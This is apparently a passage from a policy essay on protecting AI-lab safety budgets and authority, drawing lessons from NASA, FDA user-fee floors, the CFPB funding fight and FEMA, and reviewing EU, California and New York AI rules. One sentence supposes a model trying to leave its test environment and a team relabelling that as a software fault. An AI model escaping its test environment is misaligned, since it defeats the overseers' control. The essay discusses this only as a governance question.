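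Safety staff can also be too far removed from the work. The Board found that NASA's system safety engineers were already too separate from mainstream engineering to have much effect on the Shuttle's design. The Navy's reactor programme reduces this distance by regularly moving senior headquarters staff into field posts. The Board saw the opposite risk at Kennedy, where quality assurance staff worked inside the organisation that prepared the Shuttle for flight and could become too familiar with the programme to judge it well.

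One advantage of NASA's old arrangement was that a programme planning more flights could buy more checking. A separate budget does not grow with the work unless someone raises it. If the invented laboratory above gave its evaluators a separate budget of 14 units, enough for four releases, a product manager could add a fifth release at no cost to the product team and leave the evaluators 3 units short. The laboratory could prevent this by charging product teams a fixed 3 units per release and giving the money to the evaluators. Someone outside the product teams would have to set the charge, or managers would bargain it down.

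### What an AI laboratory could copy

A laboratory could fairly cheaply assign the power to grant waivers to people who don't set release dates. Suppose its rules forbid releasing a model until evaluators have finished testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A product manager who wanted to launch with half the tests done would have to ask a technical authority for a written waiver with an expiry date. The authority could be a few people, provided they had access to the model and enough staff and compute to run their own tests. Without those, they would be as weak as NASA's safety staff were in programme meetings.

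The power to classify anomalies would also work well in AI safety. If a model tried to leave its test environment, the authority would decide whether to record this as a safety incident or a software fault. The team that built the model would have an interest in calling it a fault.

Funding from headquarters is harder to reproduce at an AI laboratory. NASA headquarters oversees many programmes, and no single launch determines its income. The chief executive of an AI laboratory may control the safety budget and also depend on the next model for revenue. The closest equivalent would be a board committee that approves the authority's money and compute and must consent to any cut. This would protect the authority from the chief executive, but not from a board that wanted the model released.

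An AI laboratory's safety requirements are also less settled than NASA's were. NASA had flown one Shuttle design for more than twenty years and could measure much of what the Shuttle had to withstand. AI evaluators are still working out which tests give reliable warnings, and a new model can make last year's requirements obsolete. The authority would therefore need researchers to keep its rules up to date. AI companies also update their models far more often than NASA launched shuttles, so the authority would have to delegate routine decisions and make the serious ones itself.

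NASA's later system suggests a compromise for companies that, like OpenAI, have spread safety specialists among their research teams. The specialists could keep working beside the people who train the models, while the authority paid their salaries and decided their promotions. They would also need a job to return to after opposing a launch, because a specialist who expects to join the product team next year may be reluctant to refuse it a waiver now.

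## Laws that fix the money or the duty: drug review, consumer finance and frontier AI

NASA now pays its technical reviewers from budgets outside the programmes they check, but headquarters can still cut that money. A statute can offer firmer protection because an agency's leaders cannot legally change it on their own. Congress has set a minimum for public spending on drug review and has given the federal consumer finance regulator funding outside the yearly budget. The newest AI laws require some safety work but don't reserve any money.

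### The floor under drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund its reviews, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. The fees allowed the FDA to hire nearly 600 new reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*.

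The fees could have tempted Congress to withdraw public money and leave the industry to pay for its own regulator. Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme jeopardy*, explains that Congress added conditions, known as triggers, to remove that temptation. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if Congress has specified their amount in an appropriation act and public funding stays above two minimums. One applies to the appropriation for the whole agency's salaries and expenses, and the other to public spending on drug review. Both use the same formula:

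minimum = 1997 amount × (price index for October of the previous fiscal year ÷ price index for October 1996)

The price index is the ordinary US consumer price index. For fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, the FDA used the October 2023 figure of 307.671. The October 1996 figure was 158.3, so the FDA multiplied the 1997 amounts by about 1.94. The results appear in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

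| Fiscal 2025 | 1997 amount | Minimum after inflation | Actual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for salaries and expenses | $820 million | $1,594 million | $3,522 million |
| Public spending on drug review | $148 million | $288 million | $399 million |

Public spending on drug review could have fallen by $111 million, or 28%, before reaching its minimum. The FDA also spent $1.36 billion in fees on drug review that year. If officials had cut public spending by much more than $111 million, the agency could have lost the use of all that fee money, or about $12 for every dollar saved.

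But the minimum for public funding has become easier to meet as the programme has grown. In 2025 it was about 16% of the FDA's spending on drug review, while public money covered 23%. The minimum is also tied to consumer prices, although most of the programme's costs are for staff. It rose by 3.2% between 2024 and 2025, while the FDA raised its fees by 4.1% for inflation under a formula that includes its own pay costs.

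### Fee-funded work in the 2025 staff cuts

On 1 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees. Officials said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors. According to Skadden's *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products in Development* (2025), the cuts did affect the policy staff who wrote guidance and the project managers who kept companies informed about their applications. A staff member told Axios that the agency also lost librarians who did research for drug reviewers (*Drug industry worries about FDA delays*, 2025).

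The fee law lets the FDA spend fees on policy and administrative work that supports drug reviews, so dismissing some of the staff who did this work may have saved little public money. The law protected a total amount of spending, but managers could still choose which staff to dismiss.

A week after the layoffs, four dismissed officials predicted in Axios' *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025) that at least one of the drug and device fee programmes would almost certainly miss its spending minimum that year. FDA lawyers had advised them that it would be unlawful to continue the work if that happened. Fees paid for 83% of the payroll at the FDA's main drug centre, so losing them could have closed most of the centre.

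The margins differed between programmes. The next table uses Gaffney's figures for fiscal 2024, the year before the cuts.

| Fee programme | Minimum public spending | Actual public spending | Possible fall before reaching the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | $278.5 million | $395.0 million | 29% |
| Medical devices | $240.9 million | $280.0 million | 14% |
| Generic drugs | $127.7 million | $149.6 million | 15% |
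| Biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) | $25.9 million | $35.8 million | 28% |
| Over-the-counter drugs | $12.9 million | $38.2 million | 66% |

The former officials worried most about biosimilars, because that programme had very nearly missed its minimum in the previous four years. On the 2024 figures alone, devices and generic drugs had less room for cuts than biosimilars did.

The forecast was wrong for prescription drugs, the largest programme, which met all its conditions in 2025. Staff time on the programme rose by 3%, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees. But this figure only partly reflects the layoffs, because half of the fiscal year came before them and approved leave counts as time worked. The inspections office's time on the programme fell by 18%, although officials had said inspectors would be spared.

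The FDA also had trouble using the fees it collected. It spent about $98 million less than it took in, and its reserve grew from $297 million to $414 million. By the end of the year the main drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts that the fees were meant to add. A hiring freeze and a rule allowing one recruit for every four departures probably contributed. An AI laboratory with a protected safety budget could also leave money unspent and posts unfilled if its chief executive froze hiring.

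The part of the reserve that the FDA could legally spend would cover about 11.5 weeks of fee-funded operations, slightly longer than the 76-day shutdown at CISA. Almost a quarter of the review work would still lack its public funding.

The FDA lost about half its user-fee negotiators to layoffs and other departures shortly before talks on renewing the fee programmes were due to begin. It soon rehired some of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rehires User Fee Negotiators After Mass Employee Layoffs*. The current law expires in September 2027, and without a renewal the agency cannot collect the fees.

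The severe penalty gives managers good reason to keep spending above this kind of floor, but if they miscalculate, the function that Congress wanted to protect loses most of its income. Gaffney suggests delaying the penalty, which would give the agency time to restore its spending.

An AI laboratory could use a gentler version. Its board might withhold a tenth of the money for training new models for each percentage point by which safety spending fell below the previous year's level. Managers who cut safety spending by 3% would lose 30% of the training money. This would give them a reason to reverse the cut, and the penalty would not reduce the safety teams' budget.

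### Consumer protection paid for by the Federal Reserve

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to supervise lenders and enforce consumer law. The bureau doesn't need a yearly appropriation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must transfer whatever amount the bureau's director determines is "reasonably necessary" for its work, up to a cap. The money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings".

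A trade group for payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which requires Congress to authorise spending by law. In May 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, defined an appropriation as a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which it may be spent. The law creating the bureau did both, and the Constitution did not require Congress to vote on the money again each year.

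Congress could still change the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding terms. The bureau's funding had been capped at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 lowered the cap to 6.5%, a cut of 46%.

A cap limits how much a director may request but does not require a reluctant director to request anything. Russell Vought, the president's budget director and acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in October 2025 that he expected to close the bureau within months. He had not by then asked the Federal Reserve for more money, although the bureau reported needing about $280 million for fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*.

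In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave Vought a legal reason not to request money from the Federal Reserve. It interpreted "combined earnings" as what the Fed has left after paying interest, and the Fed had been paying more interest than it earned. Suppose the Fed takes in $100 billion in a year and pays $110 billion in interest. If "earnings" means revenue, the bureau can draw on the $100 billion, but on the Justice Department's reading it has nothing to draw on. Under that reading, a rise in interest rates could cut off the bureau's money without any decision by Congress.

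Three federal judges have rejected that reading. Amy Berman Jackson ruled first, on 30 December 2025, and called the theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau of funding (Fortune, 2025). The bureau then requested $145 million from the Federal Reserve and had received it by mid-January (Law360, *National Treasury Employees Union, et al v. Russell Vought, et al*). In March a California judge permanently barred the bureau from relying on the theory (Goodwin, *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory*, 2026).

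The third ruling came from Oregon on 25 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, Judge Ann Aiken noted that the Justice Department had subtracted interest but no other expenses, so its figure was not profit either. She also held that a director has a duty to request the money the bureau needs. By then the Federal Reserve's finances had recovered enough for it to fund the bureau under either reading, but she ruled anyway because the dispute could return if the Federal Reserve lost money again. The bureau has not appealed any of the three decisions.

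The money is therefore safe for now, but the bureau does much less with it. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it began one public enforcement action and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* reports that the bureau also cut its scheduled examinations of companies roughly in half.

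The bureau's leaders defend this as a shift towards cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and they may be right about some of the cases they dropped. But a director who wants less enforcement can get it without cutting the budget, much as British ministers could narrow their AI institute's remit even with a multi-year funding settlement in place.

### The democratic objection

Critics of insulated funding object that it weakens voters' control over government. An agency funded by yearly appropriations needs a majority in Congress every year to keep its money, while one with a permanent source keeps it until opponents can pass a law to take it away. A Congress elected to shrink the agency may struggle to pass such a law, so the agency could continue for years after losing public support.

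In the earnings dispute, critics make a narrower version of this argument. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that "combined earnings" must mean profits, and that funding the bureau from a central bank running at a loss raises a serious Appropriations Clause problem. On this view, Congress set the profit requirement as one of the limits on the bureau's funding when it gave up its yearly vote, and a court should not remove it.

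Defenders reply that Congress chose to protect the bureau and meant that protection to work in bad years. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that filed a brief for current and former members of Congress, argued that funding outside yearly appropriations was essential to the bureau's independence. A court that cited the brief agreed that Congress had intended the bureau to have steady funding.

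The July 2025 law is good evidence against the broader objection. An elected majority wanted the bureau to have less money and cut the cap by almost half, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The bureau's funding is harder to cut than a yearly appropriation, but Congress can still cut it.

Congress had lowered the cap but kept the bureau, and Vought's refusal would have left the bureau with no new money. Aiken held that Vought had tried to exercise a power over spending that belongs to Congress. Vought's supporters could also claim to be defending democratic control, since voters had elected a president who promised to shrink the government.

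The objection takes a different form at an AI company, which has no voters. If a founder or an early board guaranteed money for safety permanently, later directors could be stuck with spending that no longer reduced much risk. The CFPB's history suggests that a clear majority of the board should be able to change the amount openly, but that the chief executive should not be able to stop the money by not requesting it. An automatic quarterly transfer would achieve this more simply than a duty to request the money.

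### How many people a legal duty protects

Congress also gave the bureau specific tasks, and the dispute over its staff depends on this separate legal protection. In 2025 the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, wrote that about 200 people could perform its statutory duties. The administration tried to dismiss most of the staff on that basis, but Jackson stopped it, according to WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*. The article reports an appeal ruling in the administration's favour, but that ruling is no longer in force because the full appeals court took up the case.

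A plan filed in March 2026 would remove about half of the remaining employees, with major cuts to enforcement and supervision. Jackson must decide whether a bureau of that size could still run its complaint database and examine companies, as the law requires (Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*). In June the appeals court declined to loosen the restrictions on layoffs in the meantime (Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026)).

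The bureau and the staff union have agreed to pause the lawsuit until the Senate confirms a permanent director. Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August, and Paoletta replaced him (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). The court's restrictions on layoffs don't prevent people from resigning. About 200 regional employees have left after the bureau ordered them to move to Washington, an order it has no short-term plans to reissue (National Law Review's *CFPB Won't Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*).

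After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress protected the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) with a more general rule that barred the Department of Homeland Security from "substantially" reducing FEMA's functions and left staffing decisions to the agency. In late 2025 department officials told FEMA's leaders to submit a plan that included a 50% staff cut. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled the plan unlawful and wrote that the figure seemed "pulled from thin air", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026).

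The ruling came about nine months after the order. The department had not carried out the cut by then, but FEMA had lost thousands of employees in other ways. The case was also relatively easy, because officials had proposed to remove half the staff over the objections of FEMA's own supervisors. A judge would find it harder to decide whether a 15% cut backed by a plausible analysis was substantial. The clause requiring "sufficient" staff at CISA would raise the same problem.

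### What the AI laws require

The European Union comes closest to requiring resources for AI safety. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

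In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to assigning responsibility for managing these risks and giving the people responsible appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and compute. A signatory that kept its evaluators' salaries but took away their compute could therefore breach the commitment. The company's management body has to oversee how the resources are allocated.

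The code requires resources appropriate to the risks from the company's models, rather than a set amount, so the requirement should grow as the models become more dangerous. The FDA's floor cannot grow with risk in this way, because it still reflects the drug-review programme of 1997. But anyone can check whether the FDA has met its floor with two price figures and a set of accounts, whereas European officials would have to show that a particular team was too small for a particular risk.

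California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its unreleased models and responds to safety incidents. It must follow the framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

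If a Californian developer cut its evaluation team so far that it could no longer run the tests in its framework, it would break the law. It could avoid this by changing the framework to promise fewer tests. SB 53 allows such a change without anyone's approval, provided the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it resembles California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

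| Rules | Compulsory functions | Quantity of resources | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reporting | No amount; signatories commit to "appropriate" resources | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Risk assessment, security, incident response, outside reporting | None | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
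| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | None | The new oversight office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ widely. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $40 billion is $1.2 billion. The first hypothetical laboratory above spent $30 million a year on evaluation, so a $1 million fine would be far less than it saved by closing the team. A developer might still fear the publicity, or several fines at once.

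Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. These audits could reveal that a safety function exists only on paper, which may not be clear from published documents. How much they protect a budget depends on what the auditors examine. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they could find that it had skipped a test, but they might not notice that a team had completed every test in half the time it needed. To detect that, they would need staff numbers, compute records and the evaluators' own account of what they left out.

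Staff unions, states and private organisations brought the court cases over the consumer bureau and FEMA. But under California's law only the attorney general can seek the fine, so a safety researcher whose team no longer exists can report a danger, with some legal protection from retaliation, but cannot ask a judge to restore the team's budget.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could in principle defend a safety budget against the chief executive, and none of the state laws described here gives any such body that task. But a company short of money could still dismiss the auditor, risking only its reputation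 and its relations with the White House.

### Cuts to work that the law leaves out

A legal duty to protect one function can also make other work more vulnerable, because managers who must save a fixed amount have to cut more from the rest. Congress had set deadlines and funding for FDA reviews, and reviewers' jobs were easier to defend than librarians' jobs. In the FDA layoffs, officials publicly promised to spare the reviewers but dismissed librarians, lawyers and project managers who helped them. The reviews continued, but Skadden expected approval dates to become less predictable.

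The consumer bureau followed a similar pattern. Its complaint portal still works, and Americans sent it about 8.3 million complaints in the year to June 2026, while the bureau was closing most of its open supervisory actions. The administration could not easily close the complaint system because the law requires it, but no statute fixes how many investigations the bureau must open.

Some of this shift may be deliberate and sensible, since legislators presumably name the functions whose loss would do the most harm, and the remaining work may be less valuable. But legislators name work they can see from outside, such as a report or a response to a complaint. The internal services that support this work are harder to describe in a statute, and bank regulators had to develop a separate analysis to identify them.

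Long-term research is the work at an AI laboratory most exposed to this effect. The European, Californian and New York rules all make companies assess models and report incidents, but none requires them to pay for new safety methods that may take years to develop. The EU code calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, so a company could not keep running its 2024 tests indefinitely, but it could meet the standard by borrowing methods from universities or competitors. If every laboratory did this, fewer new methods would be available.

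In the worked example with seven functions, a law that made every function except research compulsory would have the same effect as ranking by urgency. With a budget of 70 units, research would fall below its minimum unless the managers cancelled a release, and none of these laws would require them to consider cancelling one.
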